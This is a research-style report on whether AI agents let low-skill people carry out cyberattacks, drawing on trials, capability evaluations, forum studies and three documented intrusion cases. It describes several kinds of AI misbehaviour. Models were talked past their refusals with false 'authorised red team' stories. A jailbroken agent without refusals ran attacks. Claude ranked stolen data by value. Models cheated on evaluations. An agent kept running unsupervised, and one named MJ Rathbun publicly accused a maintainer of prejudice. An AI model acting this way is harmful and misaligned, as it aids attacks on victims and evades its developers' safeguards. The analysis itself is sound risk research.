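These obstacles compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes ten steps and a beginner gets each one right four times out of five. The beginner completes the whole attack 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. An agent that is no better at any single step but makes up to three independent tries at each completes it (1 − 0.2³)¹⁰, or about 92%, of the time. This overstates the agent's success, because a model that has misunderstood the target may make the same mistake three times. A patient person with a chatbot could also retry failed steps, but an agent can do so without requiring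 patience from its user.

The user still has to install the agent, pay for it, say what they want, and notice if it gets stuck.

### People and agents on the same exercises

Most of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which contestants practise hacking legally. The organisers hide a secret string of text, the "flag", in a file or computer system with a weakness, and contestants submit the flag to prove they found a way in. This makes scoring easy and lets researchers give people and machines the same problem.

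*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of a chat assistant at a 24-hour university capture-the-flag (CTF) contest. The researchers had 17 challenges written for the contest, so the models were unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study and used the assistant. Of those 41, 22 had little or no expertise in the subject, and 17 had never entered a CTF before.

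Tang and colleagues reviewed 2,299 chat messages. Novices wrote vague prompts, left out technical details, and often repeated questions in the hope of a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". As the hours passed, many teams went from asking for help with parts of a problem to handing over the whole problem. Poor prompts often limited the teams more than the models' reasoning did.

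Agents working alone on the same challenges didn't have this problem, because they wrote their own follow-up prompts. The best of 12 combinations of agent software and model scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run. With weaker models, all the agent designs did about equally badly, so the agent loop only helps when the model is good enough.

Some contestants with little or no knowledge of capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions still used the chat assistant to learn what they were missing, and then solved challenges they could not have attempted without it. People who knew little about CTFs but had plenty of practice with AI also got competitive scores. Using a chatbot well takes skill, but a bored teenager may well have that skill.

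Schachner and Wachter studied a single beginner, one of the two researchers, as she used an open-source hacking agent over almost a year. She reported that it made starting easier by giving her an overview and a structure to follow. She had never hacked anything before, but she was a computer science student with about six years' experience of running computer systems. Researchers use "novice" both for people like her and for people who have never opened a command line, and results for one group may not hold for the other.

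### RAND's trial of chatbots and its retest with an agent

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. Participants had up to eight hours to work on three attack chains, each of which required several steps.

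AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among participants with a technical background. Novices who finished did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group, but this wasn't significant either, and it leaves out everyone who failed.

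A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a useful effect. Suppose there were 40 novices in each group and 30% of those without AI finished the easiest chain (invented figures). A measured gain of 18 points would then have a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +39 points. A trial of that size could easily miss a gain that would matter greatly across millions of people. It gives much firmer evidence about the harder chains, which the chatbots plainly did not enable novices to finish.

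Novices gained most on the early questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to keep going. Refusals slowed some of them down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

The randomised design is a strength. In Meta's earlier trial, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 employees spent an hour hacking with a search engine, then an hour with both a search engine and a chatbot. Everyone got the chatbot second, so practice could explain part of any improvement.

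RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that writes and runs programs on the user's computer. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It ran on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two models that anyone could buy access to. The prompts were plain and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only to get around frozen processes.

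RAND's bill was less than many teenagers spend on a video game. This matters because the expected cost of AI attacks used to be one reason to worry less about them. In October 2025, Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* quoted a software firm's owner who thought advanced AI attacks would need much more expensive computing.

Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is an inference, since they recruited no novices for the retest. The inference seems fairly safe where the prompts are so simple, though a beginner might not realise that a process has frozen and might close the window. Installing the program could also put some people off, but a chatbot can explain how.

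The model and the way of using it both changed between the trial and the retest, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent loop. Tang and colleagues' contest suggests that both matter, because weak models failed in every kind of agent, while people failed to use much of what the chat assistant could do. Bad advice may also have contributed to the poor 2025 results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that models from that year often gave novices wrong advice in biology.

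In the retest, one model built on progress another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. This may have made some of the later runs look a little easier than they were. Real victims face a similar risk, since an attacker's agent could reuse whatever an incomplete clean-up left behind.

Sperisen and colleagues point out that Claude Code can write and run attacks on publicly known flaws on demand, so script kiddies no longer need someone else's code to exploit those flaws. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company then built a newer version of the test because it worried that the model might have seen answers in training.

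### When a model writes the code and a novice runs it

A model can hand someone finished code to run, which is more help than advice but less than doing the whole job. Che, Poveda and colleagues tested this with models from mid-2025 in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They designed eight tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt, divided each into steps, and had experts check that the steps were feasible. Most of the ten models tested wrote code with all the necessary functions.

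Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with the models' code and some with only the internet. Those with the code completed 0.88 more steps on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.71. The code group did better in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, a result at least that strong in its favour would occur about 3.5% of the time (9 ÷ 256).

Che and colleagues also compared the groups task by task and pooled the eight results. In the pooled result, a randomly chosen person with the code had a 59% chance of doing better than one without it, where 50% means no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the small number of tasks, which is plausible because both analyses favored the group with the code. The study offers reasonable evidence that ready-made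 code helps novices somewhat, but little evidence about how much.

Weaker performers gained more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this may be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their performance without the code, some at the bottom had done worse than usual and would have improved on another attempt anyway.

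The models rarely refused a harmful job when it was split into harmless-looking steps, even though they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. But the researchers had divided up the jobs themselves, and experts had checked the result. A novice often doesn't know the steps. An agent can work them out, but then the user has to tell it the goal, which gives the model a better chance to recognise the harm and refuse.

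### Whether novices gain the most

A product manager at a security company told Communications of the ACM that novices benefit most from AI because they start from nothing. Che and colleagues' results offer some support for this, as do RAND's figures of 18 points against 5. Results from some of the largest hacking contests of 2026 suggest the opposite.

Hack The Box, which sells hacking practice and training, compared 120 teams using agents with 958 all-human teams in a three-day contest. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that in another of the company's contests, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, but the people who most needed help mostly did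 not.

Teams in these contests chose whether to use an agent, so those that did may have differed in other ways. For example, a keen team is more likely both to set up an agent and to win. The company also benefits commercially if people believe that human skill still matters. Even so, the findings fit Tang and colleagues' chat logs, in which experts gave the assistant better information and got better results. An expert can also see when an agent is taking the wrong approach.

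In other contests, people left more to the software. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an agent built from publicly available parts took first place against student teams. It needed no expert to guide it during the contest. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* found that competitors were solving previously time-consuming challenges more quickly, and that more novices were taking part in categories where few had succeeded before. It names AI as the most plausible main cause. In 2026 some entrants used agents that scanned the contest's systems and submitted large numbers of wrong flags faster than any person could, so an agent can evidently produce a lot of activity without much success.

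These findings can all be true. Experts may gain more from an agent in absolute terms, while novices become able to do things they couldn't do at all before. The threat from casual actors depends more on how likely a novice with an agent is to succeed than on who improved most. No published randomised trial appears to have measured that likelihood by giving ordinary novices a 2026 agent.

### How far the models have moved since

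The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. For example, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate as 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold under the earlier estimate.

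Two models then beat the faster trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose release was restricted, completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt. Each would take an expert an estimated eight hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of the six under the same compute limit, and the sixth without it. Every leading model has solved the institute's basic tasks since at least February 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, so those tasks no longer distinguish one model from another.

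The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks in which an attacker must move from machine to machine. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. A much harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

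The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so a member of the public might not get the same result. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. RAND's retest involved easier targets but is closer to what a casual user could do, because the researchers used models that were already commercially available.

Anyone who wants to avoid a company's safeguards altogether can use an open-weight model. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On this evidence, Schneier is a few months early in arguing that open-weight models, especially several working together, are already as good as the leading ones. If the lag held, open-weight models as capable as those RAND used in April 2026 would have been available by November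 at the latest.

### Practice targets and real ones

Nobody was monitoring the targets in RAND's challenges or trying to remove the attacker. The AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that its own ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had stronger security, but it also had no security team.

Repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice an attack. If each of 30 actions has a 5% chance of making a defender step in (invented figures), the attacker completes all 30 without interference only about 21% of the time. The persistence that makes an agent effective in an exercise could therefore expose it on a real network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model succeeded in 52% of challenges about evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor, even though it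 improved in other areas. It also made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which have the strongest protection.

Like a passive practice target, many real victims have no security team. A casual actor tends to choose whatever is close or annoying, such as a school, an ex-partner's account or a small firm, and a passive target may represent those quite well, though it represents a bank badly. A real attacker must also first find a way into the network, whereas some of the institute's ranges start the model inside it.

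CTF results also overstate what an attacker can do, because contestants know that each challenge has a solution. A beginner's real target may have no flaw that the agent can find. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a solved challenge doesn't always mean that the model carried out the intended attack.

Real-world cases suggest that the gap isn't enormous. *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who broke into 14 companies by giving vague prompts to Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, all of which exploited familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

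### Why these trials can't measure impulse

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety research should focus on measuring uplift in people, compared with what conventional tools already allow. Uplift trials can measure this quite well, but not whether participants would have bothered to attempt an attack outside the trial. Participants have agreed to take part and set aside the time, they know the hacking is legal, and they are given a target and a goal, so they never have to decide whether to attack anyone.

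Murray and colleagues have a separate term, volume uplift, for changes in the number of attacks:

Volume uplift = (attempts per actor × number of actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts per actor × number of actors, without AI)

If AI doubled both the number of attackers and how often each one tried, there would be four times as many attacks. If each attempt still succeeded as often as before, a trial that measured only success rates would show no uplift. Murray and colleagues' estimates of volume uplift were highest for phishing by amateurs and for data breaches by the next group up in skill. Nobody has run an experiment to measure volume uplift directly.

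RAND's onboarding result comes closest to evidence about motivation, since AI may have kept some novices working who would otherwise have stopped. But the participants were volunteers with up to eight hours to spend on the task. Someone acting on a dare might have quit after ten minutes with a chatbot, and the trial can't show how many such people would have finished with an agent. Testing this would require letting people start, stop or ignore the agent as they liked, preferably when they were bored or angry. An ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment with real victims, but researchers could use a harmless imitation and count how many people open it, how many give an instruction, and how many are still there when the agent finishes.

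## What low-skill users have done with agents so far

By late 2026, people with little technical skill had used AI to break into companies, town halls and the video-conferencing equipment of a United Nations office. Investigators reconstructed three of these operations in detail because the attackers left their files exposed. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an amateur who used vague prompts to break into 14 companies. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) is the security company's second report on a French-speaking operator it calls BabidiGhost. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes an attack on FortiGate firewalls, which control what enters and leaves an organisation's network.

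| | 14 companies | BabidiGhost | FortiGate firewalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Probably a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia | A French-speaking man with almost no technical skill | A Russian-speaking person or small group with low to medium skill |
| When | Early 2026; public in June | Nine days in November 2026 in one set of files, four weeks in another | 11 January to 18 February 2026 |
| What they asked for | Vague orders such as "recon this" | 1,801 orders in misspelled French | Attack plans, programs, and advice on particular victims |
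| What the AI did | Found weaknesses, wrote and ran attack code, collected data | Wrote the attack programs and carried out the attacks | Wrote plans and programs, which the attackers ran |
| Known damage | Data and logins from at least 14 companies | 1,093 servers taken over; an insurer's customer database and the archives of 13 town halls stolen | More than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries; complete login databases from several organisations |
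| What exposed them | The owner of a hijacked server copied the attacker's files | He left a server open to the internet | They kept their files on a publicly accessible server |

In a case from October 2026, a South Korean with no IT background is also accused of about 90 intrusions. An accusation is weaker evidence than recovered logs, which show what an attacker typed and what the AI did next. Ninety intrusions may not have required much persistence, since BabidiGhost took over about 39 servers a day, and at that rate 90 would take less than two and a half days.

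### What the attackers still did themselves

The man behind the 14 breaches left Claude to research a target's systems, find possible weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and gather the data. He hadn't installed the agent himself. His copy was stolen from a software developer who had been using Claude on a rented server to design websites. An intruder got into that server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later the whole installation was on a machine the attacker controlled. Help Net Security reports that he kept other stolen copies in archive folders, so he probably did this routinely. The attacks therefore ran on somebody else's account, and that person probably paid for them.

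Hermes, an agent stripped of its refusals, supplied nearly all the skill in BabidiGhost's hacking, but he gave it a lot of attention. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* reports that he had trouble finding his own output files. Faisal's *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* reports that the agent sent 5,779 requests to its model in nine days. That is only 3.2 requests for each order he typed. One request can lead to several commands, and the average may hide a few long runs among many trivial questions. Still, he typed about 200 orders a day, or one every two and a half minutes if he worked eight hours a day.

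In the FortiGate case the attackers did more of the work themselves. They used at least two commercial AI services, one mainly to write programs and plan attacks, the other for help when they got stuck inside a particular network. They once gave a model the full internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining machines. AWS found that the models' instructions were technically accurate, but that the attackers struggled whenever a network differed from the plan, because they couldn't repair a failed attempt or think of another approach.

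RAND's novices had similar trouble with chatbots, but its agent did not, so the FortiGate attackers might do better with a newer agent. The three cases don't prove this, because the targets and the models also differed.

### Easy targets and hard ones

None of the three operations required a new discovery. The FortiGate attackers looked for firewalls whose login pages were reachable from the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on those without multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no exploitation of flaws in the devices. Mirai's developers had relied on much the same negligence ten years earlier.

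BabidiGhost got in mainly through Metabase, a program that companies use to display business data. The insurer had left its copy vulnerable to a flaw known since 2023. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* covers the larger campaign. One of the flaws used in that campaign had been on the US government's list of actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 August.

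The agent targeted 19,979 Metabase servers and took over 1,093 of them, or 5.5%. Such a low success rate would discourage a person working by hand, but it hardly matters when an attack costs so little. The agent's recorded model bill was about $27, or roughly two and a half cents per captured server, though that excludes the cost of the attacker's own servers and time. The operation also continued after the loss of an API key, a code that gives a program access to an online service.

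The FortiGate attackers failed against better-defended targets. Their notes record that attacks repeatedly failed because the victim had fixed the flaw, closed the route or used a different system. In their final assessment of one victim, they described its key systems as "well-protected". AWS reports that they moved on to softer targets when they met stronger defences, and that they largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks.

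The attackers moved on to other targets when they failed, so not all of these failures count as harm prevented. How much harm shifted to other victims depends on the stage of the attack. When scanning for weak passwords, the attackers were already trying every firewall they could find, so a company that fixed its password meant one fewer victim and didn't expose anyone else. Inside a network they worked partly by hand, so giving up on a protected company left them more time to work on a weaker one. AWS gives no figures for estimating how often that happened.

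### Ten blocks in a thousand sessions

Claude and Codex have safeguards against requests like these, but they rarely blocked the attacker. OALABS found nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex in more than 1,000 sessions. The attacker presented his work as an authorised "red team" exercise, in which a company pays people to attack its own systems. When a request was blocked, he reworded it more mildly and stressed the authorisation.

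Real security staff use the same words as the attacker to describe the same actions, and OALABS's researchers set off several blocks while building a program to read the stolen logs. Most of the attacker's blocks came when he asked how to make money from the data, which is an odd request from someone supposedly testing a client's defences. He still got a list of options that included extortion and selling access. In one session, Claude ranked the victims by projected dollar value in a report called "Goldmine".

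The low count may leave out milder objections that the attacker talked his way past. He also used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation old when OALABS published its findings, and later models may behave differently. BabidiGhost avoided refusals by using an agent without them, so he depended on someone having removed them.

Research on a larger collection of logs had similar results. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's security group, Talos, of prompts and coding sessions that criminals had accidentally left online. Hackers of all skill levels mostly used closed models and easily got past the safeguards.

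All this evidence comes from attackers who made mistakes. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that programs such as Claude Code and Cursor leave a record of the prompts on the user's computer, which investigators find when an attacker forgets to protect it. The man in the 14-company case also asked Claude to edit his CV, which gave his full name, location and education, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude. A careful novice would be much harder to find, and could ask an agent how to hide. The known cases therefore probably make low-skill attackers look more careless than they are as a group.

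### Anthropic's banned accounts

Four cases can't show how common such attackers are. Anthropic is better placed to find out because it can see how people use its models. It scored the risk of 832 accounts it had banned, with technical sophistication as one component of the score. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. Sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the other components of risk, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

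Squaring the correlation gives about 0.08, so differences in sophistication account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. An analyst who knew only that a user was unskilled would have known very little about how dangerous he was in other respects. In its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), Anthropic similarly warns investigators that sophistication is no longer a reliable clue to who is behind an operation. Its examples are a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, individuals who wanted money, and a state spy. Each sustained a campaign against several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

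Anthropic chose the sample and designed the score, and either choice could have produced part of these results. Suppose that at first, 33 of every 100 banned accounts were at medium risk or above and 67 were below it. If Anthropic later banned only 26 lower-risk accounts for every 33 at medium risk or above, the higher-risk share would rise to 56% (33 of 59). That would match the increase Anthropic reported, even if the number of dangerous users had not grown.

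Studying only banned accounts can also weaken the correlation. A company may ban a user who seems highly skilled or who is doing something alarming, and it will tend not to ban users who fit neither description. An unskilled user in the sample is therefore likely to have done something alarming. Among all Anthropic users, banned or not, the correlation between skill and danger may be much higher than 0.28.

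The study is still useful evidence that some of the more dangerous accounts belong to unskilled people. It doesn't measure how often an unskilled person who tries to misuse Claude makes any progress.

### What people write on hacking forums

Research on criminal forums gives a very different impression. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts and messages about cybercrime. They selected 97,895 threads, started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025, that matched terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these threads, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

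Novices on these forums found little use for AI in hacking. They preferred ready-made scripts, which were easy to get and already worked. The people who benefited mostly knew how to program, and they used AI much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Several users explained that a beginner can't tell which part of the generated code has failed, or ask for the right fix. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability.

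The researchers also looked for cases where people had succeeded with "dark AI", chatbots without safeguards that are sold as criminal tools. Forum users were fascinated by these products, but they mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future. Nobody gave convincing evidence that a beginner had used one to learn hacking or build a working tool. People who said they had developed one such chatbot eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

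Part of the explanation is that many newcomers want to belong to a group of hackers as much as they want to hack, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for friends they can impress. One user complained that anyone who wanted to talk to a chatbot could do so elsewhere, and experienced members sometimes mocked beginners who posted AI-written attack tools. This fits the evidence that friends and rivalry are among the reasons young people start hacking.

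Safeguards also hindered these users. Early jailbreaks were easy to find, but by late 2024 users complained that new ones were scarce and usually stopped working within days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, whose makers can't disable a working jailbreak, but found them slower, worse and demanding to run. Hughes and colleagues call the evidence for safeguards "compelling", even though determined people could get around them. They think the added effort and cost kept beginners from using AI for crime on a large scale.

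The researchers then extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and closely read a further sample of 575. From January, forum members took up Claude for coding in large numbers, as ordinary programmers did. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful without expertise. People announced finished programs and then found they couldn't make money from them. Discussion of agents was mostly about dull administrative work and running fake accounts. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which suggests the companies' efforts were having an effect.

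A language model picked 548 of the 575 threads. Hughes and colleagues had found earlier that this method favoured long discussions of coding with AI and gave a misleading picture of the forums as a whole. The sample is therefore a weak basis for estimating how many members used AI. But the method should have been good at finding novices who boasted of success, which makes the lack of such boasts more meaningful.

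### How both pictures can be true

The forum study and the intrusion cases concern different people. The forums are open to anyone, so the study doesn't cover closed groups or people who work alone. Someone who can ask Claude to do everything has little reason to ask strangers for instructions. Those who succeed may also keep quiet to protect their income or themselves.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if novices were making real gains, someone would be selling them guides, tools and services, as happened with earlier methods. Beginners needed help to find and use booters and malware, but an agent can explain itself and write its own tools, so it may make such a market unnecessary. However, the researchers found an active trade in accounts, jailbreaks and AI "skills", so forum members were still willing to buy help with AI. The absence of the expected market is therefore evidence against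 large gains, but weaker evidence than it would have been for older tools.

Timing explains some of the difference. The forum data end in July 2026, before BabidiGhost's campaign and before the South Korean case became public. Most of the threads predate capable agents and describe people copying code out of a chat window. RAND's retest suggests how much difference newer models and agents can make. But timing can't explain everything, because the FortiGate attacks and the 14 breaches took place while the forums were still full of complaints.

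The two kinds of evidence also use different measures of success, because investigators count break-ins and forum members who want to earn a living count money. Hughes and colleagues argue that technical skill was never the main obstacle to profitable cybercrime, because ready-made tools had long supplied it. The harder work, they argue, was administration, dealing with customers and turning stolen goods into cash. The 14-company case fits this well. The attacker had the data, the agent's estimates of its value and a list of ways to sell it, but the logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

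The number of people trying could by itself explain the remaining difference between the forum study and the reported cases. If 100,000 unskilled people tried to use AI for intrusions and one in a thousand succeeded (invented figures), there would be 100 successful attackers and 99,900 disappointed people. The forums would be full of complaints, and investigators could still find a few spectacular cases. Security companies also have an interest in publicising those cases, and Hughes and colleagues warn that they may present a small experiment as a major trend. The forum study is the better guide to the typical novice up to mid-2026, while the cases are better evidence of what one persistent novice can do. Nobody has counted how many novices tried and failed.

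The apparent contradiction about safeguards may arise because there are two ways to get round them. One is a jailbreak posted on a forum, a general method that the model's maker can read and block. The other is a false story about an authorised test, which is specific to one conversation and looks like legitimate work. The forum users were mostly looking for jailbreaks, while the man in Addis Ababa had found a story that kept working. A beginner who doesn't think of such a story, or doesn't realise that rewording might help, may well stop at the first refusal.

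### Money, not boredom

Nearly all these cases are about money. The 14-company attacker wanted to know what his victims' data was worth. BabidiGhost ordered 13 files of 1,000 records each, with bank account numbers, and his operation delivered 7,647 emails in Belgium about fake tax fines. In the FortiGate case, AWS only suspects a financial motive, based on indiscriminate targeting and low sophistication. Those two signs would fit someone attacking out of boredom just as well. The attackers' interest in backup servers is better evidence, because criminals often disable a victim's backups before demanding a ransom.

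None of the three looks impulsive either. The FortiGate campaign lasted 39 days, BabidiGhost typed hundreds of instructions a day, and the man in Addis Ababa ran his agents repeatedly. They are the unskilled profit-seekers described earlier. Their carelessness shows inexperience, but it doesn't show that they acted on impulse, since someone who plans a crime for weeks can still leave a server open.

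It is hard to predict from these cases what a bored or angry person would do with the same agent. The prospect of money may have kept these attackers going, and someone acting on a dare might have stopped at the tenth instruction. But the difficulty of turning stolen data into cash seems to hold back many profit-seekers. Someone who only wants to embarrass a school or wipe an ex-partner's files doesn't have that problem and needs only to get in.

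The clearest signs of misuse without a financial motive come from outside hacking. Hughes and colleagues regard harassment, especially of women, as a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime. They found a forum user who in 2023 was selling AI-generated fake nudes of real women for $1 each. The seller wanted money, but a customer with a grudge needed only a photograph and a dollar. Most customers probably couldn't make such pictures themselves, since they paid for them. In early 2026 the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, let any untrained user produce sexualised images of real people, and the resulting abuse led to calls for a ban on the platform.

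## How agents turn a passing impulse into sustained action

The man known as BabidiGhost typed 1,801 orders to his agent in nine days, but few people who are merely bored or angry would type twenty. Their anger fades or a friend calls, and they abandon a plan that needs another hour of work. This loss of interest has probably protected many schools, ex-partners and small firms from impulsive attacks. An agent weakens that protection because its operator may need to stay interested only long enough to type an instruction.

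### Why most impulses come to nothing

Suppose a pupil decides in a temper to break into his school's network. Without an agent, he has to find a tool, get it working, choose a target, try it, work out why it failed and try again. He can lose interest at any of these steps. If a person continues past each step with probability q, the share of such people who finish all k steps is:

Share who finish = q^k (q multiplied by itself k times)

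The table compares an impulsive person with a committed one, using invented values of q. The two steps in the third column are opening an agent and telling it what to do.

| | Ten steps | Two steps | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive person (q = 0.7) | 2.8% | 49% | About 17 times |
| Committed person (q = 0.98) | 82% | 96% | About 1.2 times |

If each person has probability q of continuing at each step, removing eight steps multiplies the share who finish by (1/q)⁸, however many steps there were at the start. Committed people gain very little because they would have finished anyway.

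Reducing the number of steps also changes the mix of people who finish. Suppose 1,000 impulsive people and 100 committed ones start. With ten steps, about 28 impulsive people and 82 committed ones finish. With two steps, 490 and 96 do, so the impulsive share of finishers rises from a quarter to more than four fifths.

This calculation covers only willingness to continue. A person also has to get each step right, and in the earlier illustration a beginner completed ten steps in a row 11% of the time, compared with 92% for an agent that could retry. If willingness and ability are independent, an impulsive beginner succeeds about 0.3% of the time alone (2.8% × 11%) and 45% of the time with an agent (49% × 92%), a roughly 150-fold increase. The exact figure shouldn't be taken literally, but two moderate obstacles can evidently stop nearly everyone when combined.

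### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same q, that q stays constant from step to step, and that the steps are independent, none of which holds for real people.

Differences between people weaken the seventeenfold estimate the most. Suppose half of a crowd has a q of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, which keeps the average at 0.7. About 17% of the crowd would finish ten steps, because the more persistent half usually continues at each step, and 53% would finish two. Cutting the task from ten steps to two with an agent would then triple the number who finish, which is still a large effect but far less than seventeenfold.

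A person's q can also change along the way. A baffling error message may lower it for every later step, while visible progress may raise it, as RAND's finding about early help with hacking exercises suggests. Interest may also fade with time rather than with the number of steps, in which case ten quick steps would be a smaller obstacle than one slow step. For example, if half of the remaining people drop out every 30 minutes, 98% are left after one minute but only one in 1,000 after five hours.

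The steps also differ in difficulty. Installing and paying for an agent may deter more people than any later step. If only 30% get past that step, and 70% of those go on to give an instruction, 21% finish, about seven times the original share. Someone who already uses an agent for homework or office work only has to type the instruction, so his chance of finishing is 70%, or 25 times the original.

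Some people stop because they get bored, and others because they have second thoughts. A long job gives people time to remember that they might get caught, a risk that impulsive people tend to discount. An agent may carry out the harmful step without the person having to do it themselves.

No published study appears to have measured q for people tempted to misuse a computer. The known intruders are a poor guide, because BabidiGhost's q per order must have been above 0.9996 for him to have had even a 50% chance of reaching his 1,801st order. The model gives us good reason to expect agents to make the most difference to people who give up easily, but we can't use it to estimate how large that difference would be.

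### When the person stops and the agent doesn't

A manual attack ends when the attacker loses interest, but an agent keeps running without him. To stop it, the operator has to remember that it is running, check what it is doing, notice that something is wrong and shut it down. If an operator has a 30% chance each day of bothering to stop an unwanted agent, the chance that it is still running after six days is 0.7⁶, or about 12%.

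How long an agent keeps running after its operator loses interest depends on the setup. Many agents stop once they mark the task complete, and an agent on a laptop usually stops when the owner closes the lid. Scheduled tasks can start the agent again after it finishes, and a rented server keeps it running when the laptop is closed.

Agents can also persist through many failures with little human help. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Claude made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. The person overseeing the work described his part as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". A failed idea in mathematics only uses computing time, but an agent that tries hundreds of ideas on a stranger's website can do damage even with the ones that fail.

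### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented case of an agent doing more than its operator was keeping track of began in February 2026. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, in response to a task labelled "Good first issue". Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the library as a volunteer, closed the proposal, which was clearly AI-generated. The account, run by an agent named MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

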